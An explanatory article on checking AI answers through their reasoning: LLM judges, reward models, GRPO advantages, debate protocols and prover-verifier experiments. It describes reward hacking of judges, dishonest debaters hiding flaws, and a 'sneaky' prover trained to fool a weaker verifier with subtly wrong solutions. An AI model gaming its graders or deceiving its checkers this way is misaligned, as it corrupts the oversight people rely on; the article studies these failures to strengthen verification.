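# Verifying hard-to-check answers through their reasoning: AI judges, external evaluators and reward models

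## What it means to check an answer through its reasoning

Checking an answer through its reasoning is a way to grade and train language models on problems whose answers nobody can look up or test quickly. A second language model looks for faults in the argument that comes with an answer. Developers check its grades against something they trust more, such as an expert's grades, a textbook solution or a proof-checking program. They then use the grades to train the model that wrote the answer.

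A geometry problem shows the kind of case the method is for. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can lie exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős posed it in 1946 and conjectured that this number grows barely faster than n. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a disproof that one of its models had found. For infinitely many n, the proof constructs arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number.

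No answer key could confirm this result. A drawing couldn't either, because the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in the explicit version that Alon, Bloom and colleagues worked out in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. But a mathematician can check the proof step by step. One step takes a regular lattice of points in a high-dimensional space and shifts each point that lies within R − 1 of the centre in every coordinate by a vector whose coordinates all have size 1. The shifted point is still within R of the centre in every coordinate, so both points lie inside this larger region. Projecting the region onto one coordinate turns the pair into two points in the plane exactly one unit apart. A reader can confirm this step without knowing how anyone thought of it.

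Anyone can check a filled sudoku grid without the solver's reasoning, by looking along the rows, columns and boxes. A long-range forecast is hard to check by either its result or its reasoning. A prediction of a country's population in 2100 can't be compared with the real figure for decades, and reading the argument for it helps only partly. Sound steps guarantee the conclusion of a proof, but they only make a forecast more likely to be right. Much of what people want from AI, from diagnoses to research plans, falls between proofs and forecasts in how strongly sound reasoning supports the answer.

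### The verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed a rule about why such differences matter. Developers can train AI on a task more easily the easier it is to verify solutions, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions for easy verification:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is ("objective truth").
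- A check takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
- The result of the check follows the quality of the solution closely ("low noise").
- It is easy to rank many solutions to one problem ("continuous reward").

The law is a rule of thumb, and the evidence for it is weaker than one would expect of a law. Wei points out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that virtually all the popular ones of the past decade meet the first four conditions. He adds that a benchmark failing those conditions would struggle to become popular. If so, the popular benchmarks include few hard-to-verify tasks that could have shown the law to be wrong.

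The unit distance proof meets only the first condition comfortably. Mathematicians agree on what a valid proof is, though they agree less on how much detail its writer may leave out. Nine of them put their names to the checked version, and no developer can assemble nine specialists for each of the many thousands of answers that a training run produces, so this kind of checking is neither fast nor scalable. A language model acting as judge is both, but it is noisy, since it will accept some bad arguments and reject some good ones. Low noise is therefore the condition that the method must work to meet. Whether the judge can also rank answers finely depends on how developers derive a score from it.

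Wei notes that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing beforehand, for instance by writing an answer key for a mathematics contest or a set of tests for a program. In *First Proof*, Srivastava, Ward and colleagues (2026) set ten questions from their own unpublished research and kept the answers encrypted for a short time, so that they could compare an AI's proof with their own while the AI could not look up the answers. An open problem has no known answer to compare against, so checkers must rely on the hope, partly supported by complexity theory, that finding a fault in an argument is easier than producing the argument.

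### Four parts and a loop

The policy is the model that writes the answers. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and training makes whatever earned more reward more likely. The judge is a language model that reads an answer and scores or criticises it, often using a rubric, which is a list of criteria, sometimes weighted. An external evaluator is a source of assessment outside the policy and the judge, such as an expert, a search tool, a proof checker, or a reference answer, which is a trusted answer to the same problem that the judge can compare with the new one. Developers train the reward model on scored or ranked answers and use its output as the reward. Researchers often use "verifier" for the judge, the reward model or both.

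In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) used separate models as judge and reward model. Only 60.3% of the mathematics questions in their exam data, and 45.4% of those in other subjects, had a single-term numerical answer that a simple rule could check. They therefore had a large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compare each answer with a reference answer and output 1 or 0. They ran this judge while training a small policy on 40,000 questions, with four answers to each. They then used the 160,000 judgements to train a reward model about a tenth of the judge's size, which replaced the judge and needed less compute.

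In the other common design, a single model both criticises the answer and supplies the reward. This model, called a generative reward model, writes an assessment before it gives its score. OpenAI's reported "universal verifier" seems to be one. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes a complete loop of this kind for mathematical proofs.

The team at the Chinese company DeepSeek collected 17,503 contest problems that require proofs and had a model write candidate proofs. Mathematicians then provided outside judgement by scoring a random sample of them: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with sound logic overall but small errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.

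Next the team trained the reward model to list any faults in a proof, given the problem, and then predict the expert's mark. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the expert's mark and s′ was the prediction, so predicting 0.5 for a perfect proof earned half the reward. But on a flawed proof, the model could invent faults and still earn full reward if its predicted mark was right. Shao and colleagues therefore added meta-verification, a further check on whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Experts marked a set of fault reports, a second model learned to predict those marks, and its output became a factor in the reward.

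Only then does the policy learn. It writes proofs, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy towards proofs that score well. As the policy improves, its mistakes become subtler, and a reward model that learned from the old mistakes may miss the new ones. So the loop goes round again, with fresh proofs and fresh labels. In the last two rounds Shao and colleagues replaced the human labellers with an automatic procedure:

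1. The reward model writes several independent reports on each new proof.
2. For every report that finds a fault, several meta-verification runs vote on whether the fault is real.
3. If enough of the reports giving the lowest score survive the vote, the proof gets that score.
4. If no report contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to an expert or into the bin.

The team's quality checks found that these labels agreed well with expert judgement. Step 4 can still introduce errors, because it labels a proof correct when no faults are found. If every copy of the reward model misses the same kind of error, running more copies will not reveal it, and the next round of training will use the wrong label as ground truth.

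### From a score to a reward

Scores can train a reward model in more than one way. The most common is the pairwise loss. Take a problem x, a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻, and write r(x, y) for the number that the reward model gives to an answer. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives this loss from the Bradley–Terry model, in which every item has a hidden score and the chance that a judge prefers one item to another depends on the gap between their scores. When the two answers score the same, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the better answer leads by 2 points, the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by 2 points, the loss rises to 2.13. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the loss. A pairwise reward model therefore learns to score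 the better of two proofs higher, even if both are wrong, and no score means that a proof is correct.

Regression keeps the scale because the reward model learns to predict the mark s itself. Training reduces the squared error (r(x, y) − s)², so an output near 1 is supposed to mean a complete proof. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared regression with pairwise training on the same questions and responses, using ratings and comparisons collected separately from people. The choice of formula seems to matter little. On RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 choices between a better and a worse response, regression on helpfulness ratings got 93.0% right and the best pairwise model that started from scratch got 92.7%. Pairwise training on top of the regression model reached 93.7%.

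How people supply the labels matters more. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues converted ratings into comparisons by subtracting one from another, and the resulting pairwise models were comparatively poor. When two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, evaluators who compared them directly still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. The responses came from general assistant work rather than proof-marking, but coarse marks like 1, 0.5 and 0 can lose the same information. Four proofs marked 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 yield five usable pairs and one tie, which hides any difference between the two failed proofs.

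A judge can also provide a finer score without a separate reward model. Before a language model prints a score, it computes a probability p(s) for each score s it could print. The usual practice is to take the most likely score, but one can instead take the expected score, Σ s·p(s). Suppose a judge gives the scores 0, 0.5 and 1 probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 for one proof, and 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8 for another. The most likely score is 1 for both proofs, but the expected scores are 0.55 and 0.875.

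Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, measured the benefit of expected scores on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks for AI agents. Ordinary judging produced ties in 27% of comparisons. With expected scores, the judge rated the successful attempt above the failed one in 73.1% of pairs at the coarsest scale and 77.5% with twenty score levels. Used as a reward on mathematics problems, the method made training about 1.1 times as sample-efficient, a modest gain. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, likewise found that scores computed from the whole distribution usually beat the single printed score.

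*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the mean of a judge's score distribution consistently beat its most likely score. It also found that judges often become much more certain after writing out their reasoning, so that the two nearly coincide. Taking the mean may therefore help little when a judge goes through a proof line by line. Averaging several independent readings is an alternative, and in the Terminal-Bench test it raised accuracy from 74.7% with one reading to 77.4% with sixteen.

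An expected score of 0.8 on a right-or-wrong question is a probability only if the judge is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right. A judge can rank pairs correctly without being calibrated. For example, a judge whose scores all lie between 0.8 and 0.9 could rank perfectly and still score answers far too high.

### Group-relative training with four answers

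The most widely used training method in this field does not need a calibrated judge, at least not in an absolute sense. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, the policy writes several answers to the same problem, and the training process compares each reward with the average for the group. The difference is the answer's advantage. In its simplest form, for which the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the formula, the advantage of answer i is

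Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

Four proofs with scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.375. The columns on the right show the same proofs when the judge mistakenly gives one of the wrong ones a 1, which raises the mean to 0.625.

| Proof | Score | Advantage | Score after the mistake | Advantage after the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +0.625 | 1 | +0.375 |
| Sound, with a gap | 0.5 | +0.125 | 0.5 | −0.125 |
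| Wrong (A) | 0 | −0.375 | 1 | +0.375 |
| Wrong (B) | 0 | −0.375 | 0 | −0.625 |

Training raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it where the advantage is negative, with larger changes for larger advantages in either direction. After the judge's mistake, training raises the probability of wrong proof A's tokens as strongly as those of the correct proof. The mistake also affects answers that the judge scored properly. The increase for the correct proof shrinks by two fifths, and training now lowers the probability of the nearly correct proof's tokens, which it raised before.

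A false positive, meaning a wrong answer that the judge accepts, does most harm where the policy seldom succeeds. If all four proofs are wrong and the judge rejects them all, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. If the judge accepts one of them, that proof gets an advantage of +0.75 and the other three get −0.25 each, so the policy learns only from the judge's error. Even a judge that makes few errors can cause this often. If 2% of the attempts at a hard problem are right, and the judge accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones, about 71% of the proofs it accepts are wrong.

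The original form of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes matters worse on hard problems. In a group of eight answers with one accepted, the accepted answer's advantage rises from 0.875 to 2.65. In a group split four and four, it rises from 0.5 to 1. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes the formula as putting the most emphasis on prompts where nearly all the answers get the same verdict. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) showed that the division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, and that another division, by the length of the answer, softens the penalty on long wrong answers. Its version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), removes both divisions. The table follows that version.

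The same researchers also dropped the penalty for moving too far from the original model. They reasoned that the penalty keeps a policy producing answers that a learned reward model can score accurately, and that a rule-based answer checker does not need it because its accuracy does not depend on how far the policy has moved. This reasoning does not apply to AI judges, because a judge or reward model is trained on only some kinds of answer, and a policy can start producing other kinds during its own training.

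Subtracting the mean does remove one sort of error altogether. If a judge is too generous by 0.1 to every answer, the excess cancels out. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, put this in general terms. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts and ρ⁻ the share of right answers that it rejects. If its errors depend on nothing except whether the answer is right, they shrink the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers by the factor

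J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has J = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The policy still moves in the right direction on average, but more slowly. The calculation fails when the errors depend on a feature of the answer, such as its format or a confident opening phrase, because the policy can learn to produce that feature. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, and conclude that exploitability matters more than how often the judge errs.

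Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns a higher reward in this way without doing the intended task any better. Experimenters can't detect it from the reward alone, because the reward also rises when the policy improves at the task. They therefore often add a gold-standard judge, a stronger judge whose verdicts they treat as the truth and never use in the policy's reward. If the reward rises while the gold-standard score stalls or falls, the policy is reward hacking.

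### What the reward looks at

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward depends on the steps. For example, crossing out the two sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method, so the solution gets full marks under an outcome reward and none under a process reward. Gupta and Joshi point out that whether the full marks count as an error depends on what the developer wanted. If the aim is valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. For a proof, there is hardly any choice between the two rewards, because the statement to prove is known from the start and there is no separate final answer to check.

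The distinction also applies to reward models. In Lambert's account, an outcome reward model estimates at every token how likely the solution is to end in a correct answer, but its training labels come only from final answers, so it is never trained directly on mistakes in reasoning. A process reward model is trained on a label for each step. These labels record whether a step is correct, but not necessarily whether it makes progress, and a proof can be incomplete even if every statement in it is true. DeepSeek's scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 avoid that problem by covering both the steps and the completeness of the whole proof. However, a single score doesn't identify the faulty line. Under GRPO, every token in a rejected proof gets the same negative advantage, including those in correct lines. With separate step scores, each token can instead receive the sum of the rewards for the steps that follow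 it.

All of this concerns the written solution, the reasoning that a model presents as part of its answer. Current models usually first produce a private chain of thought, a longer working text that may differ from what they present. The difference can be seen in the unit distance result, because OpenAI published an abridged version of the chain of thought alongside the proof. It includes the remark "Number fields deserve a closer look", a hunch about where to search that no proof would need to contain. The proof relies on one family of number systems where, according to Alon and colleagues, another would have been somewhat simpler to write down. They could not tell from the proof why the simpler family wasn't used, and the closest thing to a reason was a line in the chain of thought that mentions possible "nuisances" with it.

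That gap is harmless for a proof, since a proof's validity does not depend on how anyone found it. It matters more for a diagnosis or a forecast, where the written reasons only partly support the conclusion and may not be the ones that produced it. A judge that reads only the written solution cannot tell whether they did. Its score still shapes the private working when that working is part of the text being trained on, because GRPO gives those tokens the same advantage as the rest of the answer.

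## Theory: when reasoning is easier to check than an answer

### A proof as a certificate

Mathematics gives the firmest support for the hope that an argument is easier to check than to produce. For example, to show that 8,051 is not prime, someone starting from nothing has to try one divisor after another, but someone given the factors 83 and 97 needs only one multiplication. Computer scientists call such evidence a certificate. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that answering some of these questions is much harder than checking a certificate.

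A written proof is also a certificate, because a reader can check each line against the few earlier lines it follows from. If the premises are true and every step is valid, the conclusion must be true. A single invalid step removes that guarantee, so long proofs are fragile. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, considers a chain of 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right. On average 99 of the steps are right, but all 100 are right only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A judge that averaged its marks over the steps would give these chains about 99 out of 100, even though most of them contain an invalid step and so don't prove their conclusions.

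The reasoning in a certificate saves the checker work but adds no new facts. The blog essay *Rethinking Verifiability* explains in terms of information theory that if the problem and the answer already determine whether the answer is right, reasoning derived from them can't add information about whether it is. A checker with unlimited computing power could find the factors of 8,051 without help. Written reasoning therefore helps only checkers with limited computing power, which include every person and every language model. A reference answer can add information, because a checker may be unable to work it out from the problem and the proposed answer.

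### Premises that the page cannot settle

In medicine, law and forecasting, the problem as written rarely determines the answer, because the answer also depends on facts about the world. Suppose a model works out a drug dose for a child at 15 mg per kilogram. The notes give the weight as 44 with no unit, so the model assumes kilograms and gets 660 mg. But the nurse wrote the weight in pounds, so the child weighs 20 kg and should get 300 mg. The arithmetic is correct, and a judge that reads only the notes and the solution may well accept the answer, even though weighing the child again would expose the error.

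Valid steps from a false premise prove nothing about the conclusion, as when a legal argument relies on an overturned ruling or a population forecast uses the wrong birth rate. A judge can't catch such an error by reading more carefully if the text doesn't contain the fact that would reveal it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having them argue in front of a human judge. They accepted this limit, since nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. In such cases the judge needs an external evaluator, such as a search tool or, in medicine, a patient's records or an expert who can examine the patient.

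Empirical arguments also differ from proofs in how their parts support the conclusion. If a diagnosis depends on ten inferences in a row, each 95% likely given the ones before, all ten hold only about 60% of the time. But unlike a proof, which fails without a step it needs, an empirical argument can rest on many separate pieces of evidence for the same claim and still hold if it loses a few.

### The dispute over verification and generation

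Researchers disagree about how far the advantage of checking extends beyond mathematics. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2024) says that Paul Christiano, a co-author of the debate proposal, believes solutions are generally easy to check. On that view, people can hand even safety research to AI systems and check the results. Wentworth gives the view a probability of about zero.

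Wentworth's main evidence is household goods. He expects that in-depth research on his fridge, keyboard or carpet would reveal flaws that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to avoid. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. A commenter on the post adds harder cases. In one, a product works only if all 100 workers do their part correctly. When it fails, a worker who built one component can't tell, even in hindsight, whether that component caused the failure. The same commenter could not confirm a proof that a particular fridge is the best choice, because its premises would include claims about the buyer's long-term values, which the buyer doesn't fully understand.

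Another commenter objects that this sets too high a standard. A buyer has far less time than a manufacturer and only needs something better than they could make alone. When this commenter looks into popular products, they mostly find good design that they had missed.

In some formal cases, producing an answer is also easier than checking it. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no program can decide for every other program whether it halts. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but a person who sees only the product would have to factor it to confirm where it came from. Those on Christiano's side reply that a checker doesn't have to deal with every possible answer. It can reject whatever it can't follow and ask for a clearer version, such as the product with its two factors attached. Asking a model for written reasoning is a request of this kind.

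A second reply is that the checker can have help. It is very hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm one when somebody points to it. So one AI system can search for faults while a person or a weaker model confirms them.

Sceptics answer that confirming one fault is little evidence about whether others remain. An attacker needs only one place to hide a flaw, so a defender has to check the whole program. Rejecting unclear answers also doesn't stop bad answers that look clear. One commenter under Wentworth's post argues that when reviewers know they are unsure about an output, they can ask for an explanation, so the dangerous outputs are those they feel sure about while overlooking something. The commenter thinks these are rare with a good reviewer, but people would mostly fail to notice them even if they were common, so the small number of recorded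 cases is weak evidence for this.

These arguments about adversaries also apply to reward hacking, which exploits a judge's blind spots even if nothing in the system aims to deceive. Christiano's side is more convincing about proofs, where the statement is fixed in advance and a critic can point to the faulty line. Wentworth's examples are most convincing when nobody has stated the standard for judging an answer or when relevant facts are missing.

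### Debate: from a long argument to one claim

Debate theory formalizes the idea of a helpful critic. In the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which one said the most true and useful things. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical question for any particular setting.

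One of the paper's examples is counting primes. Suppose one debater, Alice, says there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are really 172. She must also give the counts for the two halves, say 97 below 512 and 76 from 512 upwards. These have to add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too. Her opponent, Bob, points to the upper half, and Alice has to split that in the same way. After ten splits only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Numbers up to about a million take twenty splits.

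Irving and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE by judging a debate. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes perfect play in many board games. The theorem requires both debaters to play optimally, with no limit on their computing power, and the judge to be right about the last small claim. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't predict that trained models will play optimally.

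*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little the judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every elementary logical operation in a computation, and Bob names one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads only which operation Bob chose, Alice's result for it, and its two inputs. For a computation with s operations, this takes log₂(s) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million operations. The theorem limits only the judge's work, since these debaters also have unlimited computing power.

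### Flaws that neither debater can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose a very large number is the product of two secret primes, and Alice claims it is prime. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows she is wrong but doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. Her opponent, Bob, knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to say which, and nobody knows how to do that fast enough. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It came up in earlier experiments as well as in theory.

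Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the game so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
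4. They repeat the process on that subclaim, until what remains is small enough for a human to judge.

Alice's reward grows with the error in Bob's probability, but only if she correctly says whether it is too high or too low. If one of q subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob gives each a 1/q chance of being false. Whichever true subclaim Alice picks, his probability is off by only 1/q, so she gains little from hiding the flaw.

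The theorem has two halves with different conditions. In the first, an honest Alice wins against any Bob if she can answer all of her own subclaims correctly and her argument is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. The second half protects against a dishonest Alice and doesn't need stability. For any strategy she commits to, some Bob with limited extra computation can hold her reward down on average over many questions, though not on every one. Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so Alice can offer only a few at a time. The current version of the theorem, from July 2026, corrects an error in how an earlier preprint defined stability.

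*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, with a guarantee for each individual question. For example, Alice claims that most of 99 drug trials support a drug, and she lists 66 that she says do. If her main claim is false, at most 49 trials support the drug, so at least 17 of her 66 are misdescribed. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have a better than one-in-four chance of exposing her, without knowing which entries are false, so ρ is 4 here. If she lists only 50 trials, one false entry is enough to overturn the majority, and a random pick might have only a one-in-50 chance of finding it. The protocol lets Bob reject such a fragile argument outright.

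When subclaims have their own subclaims, Bob's chance of exposing a false answer is at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64 per debate, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance of exposing the false answer. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking every claim at the bottom level would take 970,299 judgements. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better than ρᵈ judgements if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

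This result implies that random spot checks work poorly for proofs. When a conclusion needs all of its n steps, ρ equals n, so checking one random step of a 100-step proof with one bad step finds the error one time in 100. To find it reliably, someone has to read every step or know where to look. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker such as Lean for mathematical subclaims and prover-estimator debate for less exact evidence.

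Li and colleagues note that DeepSeek's training loop, in which one model reports faults in a proof and another checks the reports, resembles a short debate. But none of these theorems covers it, because they all treat the judge's answers to the smallest questions as the truth. A language model that makes the same mistake every time would violate that assumption.

### Paying for step labels

Developers who train a reward model have to decide whether to pay for a label on every reasoning step (process supervision) or for one label on the whole answer (outcome supervision). *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of a legal compliance question with 12 reasoning steps, which needs 12 labels under process supervision and one under outcome supervision.

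Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, showed that under certain conditions the cheaper labels carry nearly as much information. They start with N answers from an old policy, each with H steps and a single total reward R. They then look for a function r̂ that gives every step a reward, such that the step rewards add up to the known totals as closely as possible. In other words, they minimise

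Σ (r̂(step 1) + … + r̂(step H) − R)²

over all the answers. One would expect this to go wrong, because r̂ could score one step too high and another too low without changing the total. But different answers pass through the same intermediate states and then continue differently. If r̂ had large errors before or after a common state, they would cancel in some answers and show up in others.

The main theorem bounds the error when r̂ estimates the average reward of a new policy. Up to a constant, the error is at most

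H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|𝓡|/δ) / N)

where |𝓡| is the number of reward functions under consideration, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and C measures coverage. Coverage is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some step in some state and how often the old policy did. So the penalty for missing step labels grows only as a power of H, not exponentially. Even so, for a fixed error the bound asks for data in proportion to H³, and going from 1 step to 20 multiplies that by 8,000. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real training may need far less.

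The theorem requires that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, that the true reward function is among those under consideration, and that C is not too large. The last condition is hard to meet for language models because the state is usually the entire text so far, so two answers that differ in one word never share a state again. As Jia and colleagues acknowledge, coverage of steps then amounts to coverage of whole answers. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 particular steps, it is 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely to produce the whole answer.

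The sum also fits proofs poorly, since one invalid step can invalidate a proof even if the other 99 are valid. Putting the entire reward on the last step would satisfy the condition, but then r̂ could not be used to find where an argument went wrong.

Emadi studies the case where coverage gets exponentially worse with length, which he places outside the theorem of Jia and colleagues. In his model, an early step leaves a signal in the outcome, and each later step weakens it. If 85% of the signal survives each step, about 20% is left after 10 steps and 0.03% after 50. The number of outcome labels needed to judge an early step then grows exponentially with its distance from the end. He recommends intermediate checkpoints, evenly spaced if every step weakens the signal equally. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study policies that gather new data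 as they learn. They found that outcome rewards are almost as informative as step rewards when coverage is good. But they also constructed two-step problems where learning from outcomes takes exponentially more attempts, as a function of the number of features that the reward depends on.

A developer can score steps without human labels by stopping a solution after a given step, having a model finish it many times, and counting how often the result is right. Jia and colleagues proved that the right quantity to reward is the step's advantage, meaning how much it changes the expected final reward compared with the average step from the same point. Rewarding the expected final reward itself can lead to a worse policy. Scoring steps this way requires a reliable check on every finished attempt. An answer key provides one for contest problems, but checking an open-ended proof still requires the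 difficult work of judging the whole argument.

A judge may also learn about steps from whole-answer labels alone. According to *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained only to predict the outcome must include information about the steps in its written assessment if its predictions are accurate and the steps largely determine the outcome. The argument is weaker when success depends only loosely on the steps, so it applies better to proofs than to diagnoses, where good reasoning can still lead to the wrong answer.

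These results imply that step labels aren't worth their cost for short problems with checkable answers and varied data, since more outcome labels can achieve the same result. Step labels are easier to justify for long solutions and for problems without a separate final answer. The theoretical bounds don't account for how people divide text into steps or how often they mislabel them, so the size of the benefit has to be measured in experiments.

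### Reading the same answer again

When a judge is too lenient, the remedy that takes the least effort is to run it several times. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 90 right answers and 180 wrong ones, so only a third of the accepted answers are right.

Now suppose that an answer passes only if four readings all accept it, and that their errors are independent. About 66 of the 100 right answers pass (100 × 0.9⁴), along with about 1.4 of the 900 wrong ones (900 × 0.2⁴), so about 98% of the accepted answers are right. But about 34 of the 100 right answers are rejected, which may be acceptable when false positives do more harm in training than missed successes.

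But if the judge makes the same mistakes at every reading, the three extra readings don't help, and the figure stays at a third. Real judges probably fall between these extremes. The third column of the table is for a hypothetical case in which 5% of wrong answers contain a fault that every reading misses, all other errors are independent, and a single reading still accepts 20% of wrong answers overall. The table gives the share of accepted answers that are right.

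| Readings that must all accept | Independent errors | Some faults always missed | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 69% | 55% | 33% |
| 3 | 91% | 60% | 33% |
| 4 | 98% | 59% | 33% |

When some faults are always missed, the fourth reading makes things slightly worse. It rejects another tenth of the remaining right answers, while almost all the remaining wrong answers contain faults that no reading will catch.

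Averaging scores has a similar limit. Emadi shows that when repeated attempts at a problem have a pairwise correlation of 0.25, no number of them is worth more than four independent attempts. The same formula applies to the average of a judge's repeated scores. Getting past the limit requires checks that fail in different ways. A different model may help, and a proof checker or search tool should help more because it doesn't depend on a language model's impression of the argument. Tests on real judges are needed to measure how much their errors overlap.

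The table also assumes a fixed set of answers, but a policy in training can learn to write more wrong answers that pass every reading. If these rise from 5% to 20% of wrong answers and nothing else changes, the share of accepted answers that are right after four readings falls from 59% to 27%, which is lower than the share after one reading at the original 5%.

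## Experiments with human evaluators

People who check AI answers have limited time and miss errors, although debate theory treats a human judge's answers to small questions as correct. Experiments since 2022 have tested how well people check these answers and whether AI can help them. Most of the evaluators were paid contractors with some relevant skill, because hiring experts with no time limit costs too much at scale.

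### Training a policy to convince a weaker checker

In 2024 a team at OpenAI asked whether a policy that learns to convince a small, weak model also becomes easier for people to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used grade-school word problems with known answers. The policy, which they call the prover, came from the GPT-4 family. The reward model, or verifier, had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. The two took turns to learn:

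1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones.
2. The prover gets an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky one for wrong solutions that convince it.
3. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, join the verifier's training data, and the next round begins.

The sneaky solutions became subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution multiplied 9 by 5 and got 36, an error anyone who knows the times table can catch. By the third round, the arithmetic was right, but the solution made Shawna five times as old as Aliya instead of three times, so a reader had to go back to the question to find the error.

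The team then gave solutions to 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct. The solutions came from the starting model, from the helpful prover at different rounds, and from a policy trained only to get the right answer. Each contractor saw a balance of right and wrong solutions and got no feedback. The team collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

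Training only for correct answers made the solutions harder to check. They grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and late in training became largely unintelligible, though the final answers were still right. Readers took longer to check them and, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimised solutions. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the policy could not solve reliably, where a developer most needs a check.

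Readers checked the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately from round to round of the game. By the end, they checked them only about as well as the starting model's solutions, but the prover solved many more problems.

Readers also got worse at spotting the sneaky solutions as the rounds went on, but the evidence is weak. It comes from a pilot with ten readers who saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain the decline.

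The verifier had to be weaker than the prover, but not too weak. When it had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable. When it matched the prover, it stopped getting harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model similar to itself. If so, a copy of the policy would be a poor judge of its answers, but they could not rule out that badly chosen training settings were the cause.

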